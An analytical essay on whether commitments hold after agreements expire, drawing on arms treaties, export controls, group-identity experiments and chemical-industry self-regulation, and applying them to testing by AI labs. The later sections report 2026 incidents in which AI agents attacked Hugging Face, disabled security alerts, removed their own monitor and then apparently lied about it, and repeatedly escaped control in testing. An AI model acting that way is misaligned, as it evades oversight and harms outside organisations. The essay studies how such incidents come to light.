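If the limits have held, habit and planning are probably part of the reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the United States and Russia designed their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels. It predicts that without an agreement they will fall back on distrust and worst-case planning. Plans for nuclear forces take years to change, so ten months is too short to tell whether either side has started changing its own.

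A few smaller arrangements have survived. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still use Cold War measures to reduce the risk of accidental war, such as notifying each other before missile launches. Each benefits regardless of the other's arsenal, since neither wants the other to mistake a test for an attack. The article also suggests that China might accept a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because it is unlikely to reach that number anyway. Such a limit would be easy to keep, but it would not restrain anyone for some time.

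Putin offered to keep the limits for one year, which ends on 5 February 2027. Lavrov's version has no end date, but a government that wanted to drop the limits could point to Putin's.

### Export controls between CoCom and Wassenaar

CoCom, the committee that controlled Western exports to the communist countries, operated without a treaty. Its members, 17 by the end, met in Paris and agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell to those countries without the consent of all the others. CoCom had no inspectors. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and CoCom learned of the sale only because a whistleblower at a trading company wrote to the committee.

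After the Soviet bloc collapsed, the members of CoCom, the Cold War committee on export controls, agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it stopped work on 31 March 1994. They also agreed to keep its control lists in their national regulations while they negotiated a successor that Russia could join. That successor was the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members agreed on it in December 1995, gave it final approval in July 1996 and began applying its lists that November, 31 months after CoCom closed.

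The members kept most of the controls during the gap, but they immediately lost the power to block each other's sales and never recovered it. Within days of the closure, the United States let its companies sell many civilian computers and much telecommunications equipment to Russia and China without individual licences. Under Wassenaar, each government decides for itself which sales to approve. It tells the others which sensitive sales it has refused, and reports afterwards if it approves a sale much like one another member recently refused.

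It is hard to say how strictly members applied the old lists in the period between the two bodies, because none of them had to report its licences to the others. The members were mostly allies and may have trusted each other. They also expected to meet again soon in the new arrangement, and those that depended on American technology had good reason not to annoy the US government. The lists were already part of national law, so a government that did nothing kept its controls, whereas a lab whose testing contract has expired has to act if it wants to continue. National rules don't end when a joint body does, which may be the most useful feature of the case for anyone designing an AI agreement.

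The Wassenaar Arrangement stayed open, but some of its members' most important cooperation took place outside it. Russia is a member and decisions need consensus, so adding new technologies to the control lists became difficult after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States and several partners instead introduced similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment through their own laws.

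### Sight, successors and the wish to build

| Limits | Legal end | What the parties could see afterwards | Successor expected? | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | December 1936 | Shipyards, but not the true size of hidden ships | Not with Japan | New battleships from the next day |
| SALT I | October 1977 | Launchers | Yes | Both kept the freeze for 20 months, until SALT II |
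| SALT II | Never in force | Launchers | Uncertain | Ceilings largely kept until 1986; Soviet cut not made |
| CoCom | March 1994 | Little of each other's licensing | Yes | Lists kept, power to block sales lost, some controls relaxed |
| START | December 2009 | Launchers, but no inspections | Yes | No surge in the 14 months before New START |
| INF Treaty | August 2019 | Missile tests and some deployments | No | Banned type tested within weeks; deployments later |
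| New START | February 2026 | Launchers, but not warheads | No | No clear public evidence of a breach by December 2026 |

Restraint lasted longest under SALT II, where satellites could count most of what the treaty limited. This fits the narrow form of the institutional view, because the parties still had the information they needed. But the INF case shows that information isn't enough when nobody acts on it. Neither Britain's new battleships nor the Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961 was secret.

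Expecting a successor agreement also seems to help. In the three cases where the parties were negotiating a successor with good prospects, they mostly kept to the old terms. A government that breaks a limit during such a gap risks losing the next agreement, so it still has a reason to comply after the treaty expires. New START may be an exception, since its limits appear to have held without any talks, but the evidence is weaker because nobody can count the warheads.

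The simplest explanation is that states kept the limits they had no strong wish to exceed. It fits every case in the table, and it doesn't rely on hindsight, because plans made before the agreements lapsed also support it. Japan had already designed its giant battleships, and American firms were already pressing to sell computers to Russia and China. The United States and Russia, by contrast, had planned their nuclear forces to fit New START. On this evidence, the interest-based view does better than its rivals at predicting which limits would fail.

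It doesn't explain as well what the parties kept to. Lavrov promised to keep to the numbers in the expired treaty rather than some convenient number of warheads, just as Roche and BASF seem to have kept the prices their cartel had set. Without New START's limits of 1,550 and 700, each side would have had trouble saying what counted as restraint by the other. Former members can therefore keep using an agreement's terms to coordinate after it stops binding them, as long as they still want roughly what it required.

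The American and Soviet governments had almost no shared identity when they kept the SALT limits, so restraint doesn't require one. CoCom is the only case in the table where shared identity might have mattered much, and there the expected successor and American pressure could also explain the restraint. Norms are harder to rule out. The promises of 1977, 1982 and 2026 all took the form "as long as you do", which a conditional cooperator would say, but so would a selfish player threatening to retaliate. When New START expired, Peskov said that Russia would be guided "primarily by its national interests".

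SALT I, the gap after START and the naval treaties don't help distinguish among the four views. In the first two cases, the parties could see each other's launchers, expected a new treaty and had little wish to build more. In 1937 Japan hid its largest ships, had rejected a new treaty and badly wanted a larger fleet. Reagan's decision to give up a working submarine for a treaty he had condemned is slightly more informative. But the submarine was old, and the Soviet Union was better placed than the United States to add warheads quickly if the limits collapsed.

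The difference in speed between AI and nuclear weapons matters as much as the difference in visibility. Ten months without a treaty is a short time for a nuclear arsenal because a new submarine takes years to build, which gives each side time to notice and respond. An AI lab can release several models in ten months. The limits that survived were also mostly set close to what the parties already had. A promise to hold back a finished model is more like the cut that the Soviet Union was supposed to make under SALT II but never did.

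## Whether shared identity holds when breaking ranks pays

To test whether people care about a group when caring costs them money, experimenters can create a group and let its members profit at each other's expense. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, sorted students at the University of Michigan into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Members of each group then had ten minutes to chat online and help one another name the painters of two more pictures. Each participant also divided tokens between other people before playing two-person games for money. In many of these games, the second player could help or hurt the first, sometimes at her own expense, and had to say what she would do with a partner from each group. A control group played the same games without being sorted into groups. Across several variations on the design,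 the study covered 562 people and 24 games.

Chen and Li assume that a player values a weighted average of her own payoff and her partner's. When she was ahead of her partner, she gave his payoff a weight of 0.474 if he belonged to her group and 0.323 if he didn't. When she was behind, the weight was about zero for a group member and −0.112 for an outsider, so she would give up a little of her own payoff to reduce an outsider's lead.

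Weights of this size turn the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, into an assurance game. A player who defects alone gets 5 and her partner gets nothing, which she values at 0.526 × 5 = 2.63 if they belong to the same group. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to her, because the weights make no difference when the payoffs are equal, so she prefers to cooperate with a partner who cooperates. If her partner defects, she prefers to defect too, since mutual defection is worth 1 and cooperating is worth about −0.04. She should cooperate if she is at least 74 per cent sure that her partner will.

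| Partner | Weight on his payoff when he is behind | Weight when he is ahead | Value of defecting alone | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 0.474 | −0.008 | 2.63 | 74% |
| No groups | 0.427 | −0.049 | 2.87 | 90% |
| Other group | 0.323 | −0.112 | 3.39 | No amount is enough |

The earlier calculation with the identity weight α assumed that a lab cares equally about its rival whether the lab is ahead or behind. Chen and Li's participants mostly stopped caring about their partner once the partner was ahead. If labs behaved the same way, a lab that identified with its rivals might hesitate to leave them behind, but it would not accept being left behind.

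The effect also depends on how much a lone defector can get. Two members of the same group would stop cooperating if that payoff rose above about 5.7, only 14 per cent more than the 5 in the example. The students took home less than $20 on average, and there is no obvious reason to expect a company with billions at stake to be less sensitive to temptation.

Creating groups also significantly lowered expected earnings when partners came from different groups, compared with the control group, but did not significantly raise them when partners came from the same one. A stronger identity among American labs, or among allied governments, could therefore make cooperation with China on AI harder.

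### What group members expect of each other

Group members may cooperate because they care about each other or because they expect fellow members to return the favour. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of many experiments to separate these explanations. People were 0.32 standard deviations more cooperative with members of their own group than with outsiders. If choices follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about a group member would be more cooperative than one about an outsider 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

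The gap was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each person's payoff depended on the other's choice. It was only 0.19 in games such as the dictator game, where the other person could do nothing in return, so people show some favouritism towards their own group even when they can expect nothing back. The gap was also larger when both people knew that they belonged to the same group than when only one did.

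An experiment by Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari, which Chen and Li describe, supports the idea that expectations play a role. Participants in a version of the prisoner's dilemma cooperated more with their own group than with outsiders when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when participants believed they were moving first and their partner would respond to their choice, apparently because they no longer needed group membership as a reason to expect cooperation in return.

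Expected payoffs probably don't fully explain why people trust their own group more. *Beyond Reciprocity* (Haque and Hackel, 2025) found that people favoured group members even when outsiders offered similar expected payoffs. Shared awareness of membership strengthened this favouritism, so common knowledge may matter partly because people value trusting someone who knows they belong together.

Reputation may be a better basis for cooperation between labs that don't identify with each other. In *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) found that concern for reputation made people more cooperative with outsiders as well as with their own group. But a lab can gain a reputation for testing only if others can see that it tests.

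### How deep an assigned identity goes

People vary widely around these averages. In Chen and Li's main design, only 39 per cent of participants treated the two groups differently in any of their games. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, also cite evidence that group bias may depend more on the individual than on the history or nature of the division. If so, a lab's loyalty to a common cause could change when a new chief executive takes over.

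People can also feel attached to a group without acting on it. The online chat raised participants' reported attachment by about one point on a ten-point scale, but it significantly changed behaviour in only one of the 24 games. Similarly, lending testers between labs could produce friendships but have little effect on when anyone releases a model. The effect of group membership on behaviour may also fade quickly. When participants played the games straight after joining their groups, 56 per cent treated the groups differently, compared with 39 per cent when the chat and the token task came in between. The difference is only weakly significant, but Chen and Li suspect the groups' influence wore off during the session, which lasted about an hour.

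People cooperate more when their group identity is stronger. Chen and Li cite an experiment by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman, who concluded that "just being identified with a team is, alone, insufficient to overcome self-interest", but that solving problems together increased cooperation. Another study found more cooperation within real Swiss Army platoons than between them. Neither result shows what happens when members have years to reconsider and a great deal to gain from breaking ranks.

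Group identity also affects punishment. Chen and Li's participants were 19 percentage points more likely to reward a fellow member than an outsider for good behaviour, and 13 points less likely to punish one for bad behaviour. The earlier model predicted this problem for labs that care about each other, because their threats to retaliate are hard to believe. In a bargaining experiment by Kendra McLeish and Robert Oxoby, however, people punished unfair offers more severely when they came from their own group. Members may therefore forgive each other's selfishness in some settings but treat it as a betrayal in others.

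### Atomic secrets between allies

Britain and the United States shared a language, a recent victory and a community of physicists who had built the atomic bomb together. Their nuclear cooperation still collapsed within about a year of the war's end. This was a severe test of shared identity, because the Americans could keep something extremely valuable to themselves.

The British were the first to put their own advantage ahead of cooperation. In 1941 they led in the science and showed little interest in President Roosevelt's proposal for a joint project. According to Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, did not want to press the Americans to build the uranium enrichment plant. Cherwell said that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy". A year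 later the American project was far ahead, Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join them.

Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. It pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and required each country to get the other's consent before using it. In 1944, at Hyde Park in New York, they agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war until both decided to end it. But Roosevelt told nobody in his government about this agreement, and it had no effect after his death.

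In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also known as the McMahon Act. The bill had originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. While Congress was debating it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the wartime project, later went to prison. The final act made passing on restricted data punishable by death. According to UK Defence Journal, nuclear cooperation declined through 1946 and ended when the act took effect on 1 January 1947. The act also, in effect, treated the Quebec Agreement as binding only on Roosevelt's administration.

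Senator McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such act if Congress had known about the Quebec Agreement. There is reason to doubt this, because the congressional committee on atomic energy did not want to resume cooperation even after the administration had to tell it about the agreement in 1947. Brown writes that two of the concessions to Britain troubled those who saw the bomb as the ultimate guarantee of American security. Britain could veto the use of American bombs, and it was receiving half the uranium from the Congo while the American programme was short of it.

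The administration therefore negotiated a new arrangement, the modus vivendi of January 1948. Britain gave up its veto, the United States got more uranium, and the British were to receive some technical information in return. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, Britain asked for complete collaboration, but the Americans already had what they wanted from the deal. The exposure of Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 ended what hope remained. Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

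Automatic Ballpoint's *Underground Testing* (2010), a post on a personal blog, argues that close cooperation on atomic weapons continued "underground" for the whole twelve years. Some cooperation clearly did continue, including the exchanges under the modus vivendi, and there may have been more that is not in the formal record. But the British did not know the American plan for an air war that would be launched partly from bases in Britain, and this severely limited their own defence planning. They also built their own atomic bomb, tested it in October 1952, and decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb. If close cooperation had continued on the subjects that mattered most, they would not have needed to do much of this expensive work.

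### Why the physicists could not keep it going

The people who identified most with the joint project did not control it. Many scientists in both countries wanted openness or international control, but Congress decided what they could lawfully share. The spy cases also made the scientists' shared outlook suspect. Brown notes that May's plea of social responsibility closely resembled opinions loyal scientists were publishing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Congressmen who wanted to keep secrets had trouble telling principled internationalists from spies, and they could avoid having to do so by refusing to share with either group.

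President Eisenhower's sympathy wasn't enough either. He thought the act put unreasonable restrictions on America's allies, and Congress relaxed it in 1954, but Britain got few practical benefits. Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's special assistant on atomic matters, was consistently less willing to share than the president. The memory of the wartime partnership was also fading in Washington. According to a summary from University of Toronto Libraries, Churchill asked in 1953 for a written history of the joint work because he thought American officials were unaware of Britain's contribution.

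In March 1946, five months before Truman signed the McMahon Act, the United States and Britain secretly agreed to share almost all of their signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting foreign communications. They kept sharing it throughout the atomic dispute. The governments and their shared identity were the same in both fields. But in signals intelligence, each side had listening stations and codebreakers that the other wanted, and executive agencies could run the arrangement without asking Congress. In atomic weapons, the United States would have been giving up a monopoly for much less in return. The allies cooperated where it suited both of them, just as Roche and BASF cooperated on some vitamins and competed on others.

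The United States and Britain resumed full atomic cooperation once Britain had more to offer in return and the Americans were more worried about the Soviet Union. The Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, and Britain's new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?" Britain tested a hydrogen bomb that November. In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the United States share weapons information with allies that had made substantial progress on their own weapons, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defense Agreement.

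Friendship probably helped at that stage. Eisenhower and Macmillan had worked together during the war, and the United States made no comparable agreement with France after France tested its own bomb in 1960. Shared identity may have influenced which ally the United States chose once it wanted to share, but it had not been enough to make the United States share in the previous twelve years.

The parallel with AI suggests that researchers' shared outlook may not hold labs together. A lab with a clear lead would be in the same position as the United States was. If even one researcher passed model weights to a rival, contact between labs could look like a security risk.

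### New Zealand after 1986

The ANZUS treaty of 1951 committed Australia, New Zealand and the United States to act together against a common danger in the Pacific. In 1984 New Zealanders elected a Labour government that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a given ship carried them, so in early 1985 New Zealand turned down a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan*. The United States cancelled joint exercises and sharply reduced the intelligence it supplied. In August 1986 it formally suspended its security obligations to New Zealand. New Zealand put its policy into law the next year and never withdrew from the treaty.

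| | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States from 1946 | Most exchange of atomic weapons information | Uranium sharing, limited technical exchange from 1948, signals intelligence |
| New Zealand and the United States from 1985–86 | Security guarantee, joint exercises, much military intelligence, most senior contacts | Signals intelligence, Antarctic logistics, trade |
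| New Zealand and Australia from 1985–86 | Three-way exercises and council meetings with the United States | Defence cooperation, exercises, their own treaty obligations to each other |

Much of the evidence on intelligence comes from the New Zealand journalist Nicky Hager, whose book *Secret Power* (1996) drew on interviews with intelligence staff. He found that New Zealand's signals intelligence agency remained closely integrated with the American-led network after the break, although the public believed the United States had cut the country off. The agency opened a new satellite interception station at Waihopai in 1989. David Lange, prime minister during the dispute, wrote in the book's foreword that he hadn't known how far the integration went.

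Officials who had worked together for decades kept cooperating after their governments fell out, apparently without telling the prime minister everything. Shared identity could explain this, but the institutional and interest-based views also predict it. New Zealand's part in the network rested on a separate agreement, which the ANZUS dispute did not end. Its stations also covered parts of the South Pacific that the larger partners would otherwise have had to cover themselves.

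The limits of the American punishment of New Zealand are somewhat better evidence of shared identity. The United States did not impose trade sanctions, and the secretary of state, George Shultz, said that the two countries would part company as friends. New Zealand's trade was small, and a dispute over butter and lamb would have annoyed Australia too, so the United States gave up little by holding back. But American officials worried that Japan and other allies might copy New Zealand's policy, so a state that cared only about deterring imitators would have had some reason to go further.

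That worry also explains why the United States reacted so firmly to a friendly country's refusal. Losing port visits to small, remote New Zealand did it little military harm, but other allies were watching. Shared membership made the refusal more dangerous as an example, which fits McLeish and Oxoby's finding better than Chen and Li's.

Military ties between the United States and New Zealand took about a quarter of a century to recover. New Zealand sent special forces to Afghanistan in 2001, the two governments signed declarations on closer cooperation in 2010 and 2012, and in 2012 New Zealand rejoined RIMPAC, the large American-led naval exercise in the Pacific. Even then, the United States did not formally restore the treaty guarantee. The two countries were cooperating again although neither had changed its policy on nuclear ships.

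The strongest evidence that shared identity sustains cooperation comes from New Zealand and Australia. Australia's government disapproved of the port policy and kept its own alliance with the United States, but it continued to train and plan with New Zealand, and in 1989 the two ordered frigates of the same design. However, their treaty obligations to each other remained in force, and Australia had its own reasons to want a capable neighbour. The ANZUS record therefore supports only the modest claim that identity can keep a dispute on one subject from ending cooperation on others. Similarly, if AI labs fell out over pre-release testing, security staff who knew one another might keep warning each other about attacks, as long as the labs had not tied both activities to the same contract.

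### Chemical firms on their honour

Competing companies have less reason than allied governments to feel that they belong together, but a disaster can give them a reason. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant owned by an American company's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal. Public trust in the whole chemical industry fell, including in firms that had nothing to do with the plant. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian firms had begun three years earlier. Every member had to accept its principles and codes on pollution, accidents and the handling of chemicals.

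For more than a decade the association relied mostly on members' own reports and on peer pressure, with executives meeting in regional groups to compare progress. It did not require outside audits of firms' claims, and it is not known to have expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes. Firms could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the public inventory in which American factories report their toxic releases, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Firms whose plants polluted more than was usual for their line of business were more likely to take part. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

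Von Stein found the opposite among governments, where those already behaving well were the most likely to sign. A programme without penalties can attract firms that need a better reputation more than they want to change. A lab with a poor safety record would have the same reason to sign a voluntary AI pledge.

King and Lenox's result does not prove that the programme made members worse. Dirtier firms may have had plants that were harder to clean up. The programme could also have led outsiders to improve, perhaps because customers and regulators began to expect more of everyone, in which case comparing members with outsiders would understate its benefits. In a 2013 study of about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of taking part from the reasons for joining. They still found that members'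 plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

Their companion study of accidents found the reverse, with membership reducing the likelihood of an accident at a plant by roughly two-thirds. The two findings are compatible if firms followed the codes where doing so served their own interests. An explosion destroys a firm's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, but a little extra pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Michael Barnett and King (2008) also found that an accident at one chemical firm did less damage to other chemical firms' share prices after Responsible Care began, so members had a common reputation worth protecting.

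In the 2000s the association, by then the American Chemistry Council, began to require members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, and to publish figures on individual companies' performance. Members could no longer meet the codes just by reporting that they had. Because certification and publicity began together, a later improvement would not show which was responsible. The auditors certified how a firm managed its risks but did not limit what it could release. The White House Accord also relies on auditors to check companies' controls, so it could have the same weakness.

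The accident finding is more encouraging for AI than the pollution finding, because a lab whose model caused a disaster would suffer too. But much pre-release testing is meant to find dangers to people outside the lab, and a lab that tested a little less would usually face no consequences.

### Where identity was enough

Shared identity had a measurable effect in laboratory games when the gain from defecting was modest and players could be fairly confident of each other. It was not enough to secure cooperation between Britain and the United States on atomic weapons until each had something the other wanted and American law allowed the exchange. After 1986 it may have helped preserve cooperation with New Zealand, but that cooperation served all the parties anyway. Chemical firms in Responsible Care apparently reduced the accidents that hurt them but neglected pollution that did them no harm.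 Shared identity therefore seems able to sustain a commitment after enforcement ends if keeping the commitment requires little sacrifice and the people who share the identity also make the decisions.

Like the institutional view, this condition implies that labs would more readily keep sharing warnings about attacks after a testing body closed than keep promises to hold back finished models. Only a few cases support the condition, and all the historical ones have other explanations.

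One well-documented exception would considerably weaken the claim that shared identity fails when members would gain by breaking ranks. Historians might find that American officials knowingly gave Britain valuable weapons designs before 1958 and got nothing in return, or that chemical firms with strong ties to the programme made expensive cuts to pollution that nobody was measuring. For AI, the most persuasive case would be a lab that delayed a profitable release to run a test after its obligations had ended, even though neither rivals nor regulators could have found out if it had skipped the test. The lab's internal records would have to show that its executives expected to lose money and gave the common goal as their reason.

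Even this limited conclusion could be too strong. If experimenters told players exactly how likely their partner was to cooperate, and players then treated their own group no better than outsiders, shared identity would matter only because it shapes what people expect of each other. A lab with good information about its rivals would not need it. Haque and Hackel's result suggests that identity does more than this for trust between individuals, but nobody has shown the same for companies with investors.

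## What rivals can see of each other's AI work without a joint testing body

When the testing body in the four-lab example closes, each lab loses four things. Its staff can no longer attack a rival's model before release. The labs stop running the same tests, so they can't easily compare results. They lose a protected channel for sharing findings too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for a cyberattack. And nobody independent of the developer tells the other labs that a model has passed. Each of these has a substitute, but most substitutes serve the developer or the public, and a rival learns only what gets published.

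### Outside evaluators under contract

The best substitute for early access is an outside evaluator who works inside the lab. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026. Apollo Research will see selected models, including some unreleased ones, and judge whether the models could secretly work against their developers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic is giving six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, but not user data, legal material or details of how it builds its models.

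This may be deeper access than a tester on loan from a rival would get. But the rival gets only a report, and the lab can remove parts of it. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that Apollo will publish two reports from a four-month project. OpenAI can have confidential data and some evidence removed, but it can't have a conclusion removed because it is unfavourable. A rival might therefore learn that a model passed but not how hard the test was.

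Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, though it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Even with better contract terms, a lab's trade secrets can include facts that readers need to judge a model's risk.

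The precautions against leaks could also make comparison harder. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, but someone who had worked inside both would be best able to judge whether their tests were equally demanding. METR has agreements with both labs and could make this comparison if they let its staff share with each other what they learned at each lab. Even then the answer might be uncertain, since Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

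### What labs publish, and what they find in each other's models

A lab usually releases a new model with a system card, a document describing the tests it ran and the results. Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of this testing still happens inside the companies and that their methods differ. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, while Google DeepMind combines them with specialist teams that try to break a model's safeguards. In November Anthropic published a paper arguing that single-question tests can miss how a model behaves over a long conversation. So a lab could truthfully report that its model passed a test even if the result was very weak evidence that the model was safe.

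Rivals can spot omissions in a lab's system cards. If a lab reported a biological weapons test for three models in a row and not for the fourth, its rivals could notice on the day of release. They would have no such clue if the lab kept the test but cut it from six weeks to two.

Rivals can also test a model themselves once it is on sale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards switched off, and both published their findings. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that they later came close to a formal deal. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, writes that the proposed contract would have been legally binding, covered only commercially available models, and barred each company from keeping the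 other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the companies dropped the deal after reaching the contracts stage, but the source is an investors' website and the claim needs better support.

A rival has a strong incentive to find faults, so a clean result from one would be stronger evidence than a clean result from an evaluator the developer chose. But the rival's test comes after the model's release, too late to inform it. The test also reveals little about the versions a lab uses internally. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models.

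Labs can still share findings too sensitive to publish through private channels, such as the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Labs are more likely to use these channels to share warnings than to admit that they have skipped a test.

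### How late outsiders learned of incidents in 2026

Incidents involving the labs' own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, give a rough idea of how quickly news gets out. The best known is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The dates of that attack come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and from Fortune. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure.

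| What happened | When | When outsiders learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible | 3–5 days for the attack, at least 7–9 for its source |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
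| Behaviour in six OpenAI reports on its models | Previous six months | 16 September | Up to 6 months |
| An OpenAI agent switched off security alerts | 3 October | 20 October | 17 days |
| An OpenAI agent removed its own monitor | 6 October | 20 October | 14 days |
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times in testing | Dates not public | The total, on 16 November | Unknown |

Outsiders learned of incidents soonest when there was a victim outside the lab. OpenAI told California that it learned of its agents' attack days afterwards, from Hugging Face. When an incident stayed inside the company, outsiders had to wait for a voluntary report, such as those OpenAI began to issue under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A lab also can't report what it failed to record. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes the two October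 cases and adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that 80 is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. Outsiders would have had to know of 20 to match the threshold of 0.25 in the earlier example. The Hugging Face attack, the six September reports and the two October cases make nine, or about 11 per cent. The count is crude because some of the nine may not be among the 80, and OpenAI and outside researchers have reported others. OpenAI told the state about the 80 during an investigation in which the state had issued subpoenas, which no rival lab can do.

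These figures probably overstate the chance of discovering a skipped test. None of the incidents involved breaking a promise to test, and a skipped test would leave even less evidence than they did.

Reporting could become faster under a Senate bill mentioned in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. It would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents that pose an acute national security risk. The bill isn't law, and the reports wouldn't necessarily reach other labs. In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

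### What a delay does to the threshold

The threshold of 0.25 assumes that a lab which discovers a breach does so in the same release cycle and responds in the next. Suppose instead that the news arrives *k* cycles late. With the example's payoffs, a lab that cheats in every cycle gains 2 per cycle until its rival responds and loses 2 per cycle afterwards. Cheating therefore pays unless the cycles after the response carry at least half the total weight, once the lab has discounted the future. That gives

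*q* ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δᵏ⁺¹ − δ).

| Delay, at one release a quarter | Lowest sufficient *q* if δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| One quarter | 0.42 |
| Two quarters | 0.89 |
| Three quarters | No value is enough |

Outsiders learned of the earliest Anthropic breaches about one quarter late, and of the behaviour in OpenAI's September reports at most two quarters late. With a two-quarter delay, even the joint body's detection rate of 0.6 would not sustain cooperation. An evaluator who finds nearly everything but publishes twice a year may therefore deter less than one who finds half as much and reports at once. Labs that release models more than once a quarter would need even faster reports.

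### People who know

Staff are the most likely source of news about a skipped test. Suppose 30 people at a lab know about it, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of telling outsiders during that release cycle. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent, just above the threshold. If fear of their managers cuts each person's chance to 0.5 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 14 per cent. Small changes in how a lab treats its internal critics could therefore determine whether rivals can rely on its promises.

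This is why it matters that California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI told NPR that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem that every major lab had identified. Leaks are also an unreliable basis for retaliation, because colleagues tend to stay silent or speak up together, and a rival can't easily tell an honest account from a grudge.

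The next table compares different kinds of conduct. Its last column is a judgement, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

| Conduct | Who outside might notice | How soon | Chance of discovery above 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model without a promised report | Anyone | The same day | Yes |
| Building a very large data centre | Satellite analysts, readers of building permits | Before it opens | Yes |
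| Letting an agent damage another organisation | The victim | Days, longer to trace the source | Probably |
| Cutting a test short | Staff, an embedded evaluator | Months, or never | Probably not |
| Using a risky model internally | Staff, an embedded evaluator | Months, or never | Probably not |

### What states can see of data centres and chips

Governments can see hardware more easily than labs can see each other's tests. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it requires large physical sites. If a treaty capped the computing power used for training, other states could look for sites where someone might be exceeding the cap.

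*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre would have to be to escape detection. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a conspicuous cooling plant. One program for classifying satellite images caught every data centre in its sample above that size and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment like that of a hotel or supermarket.

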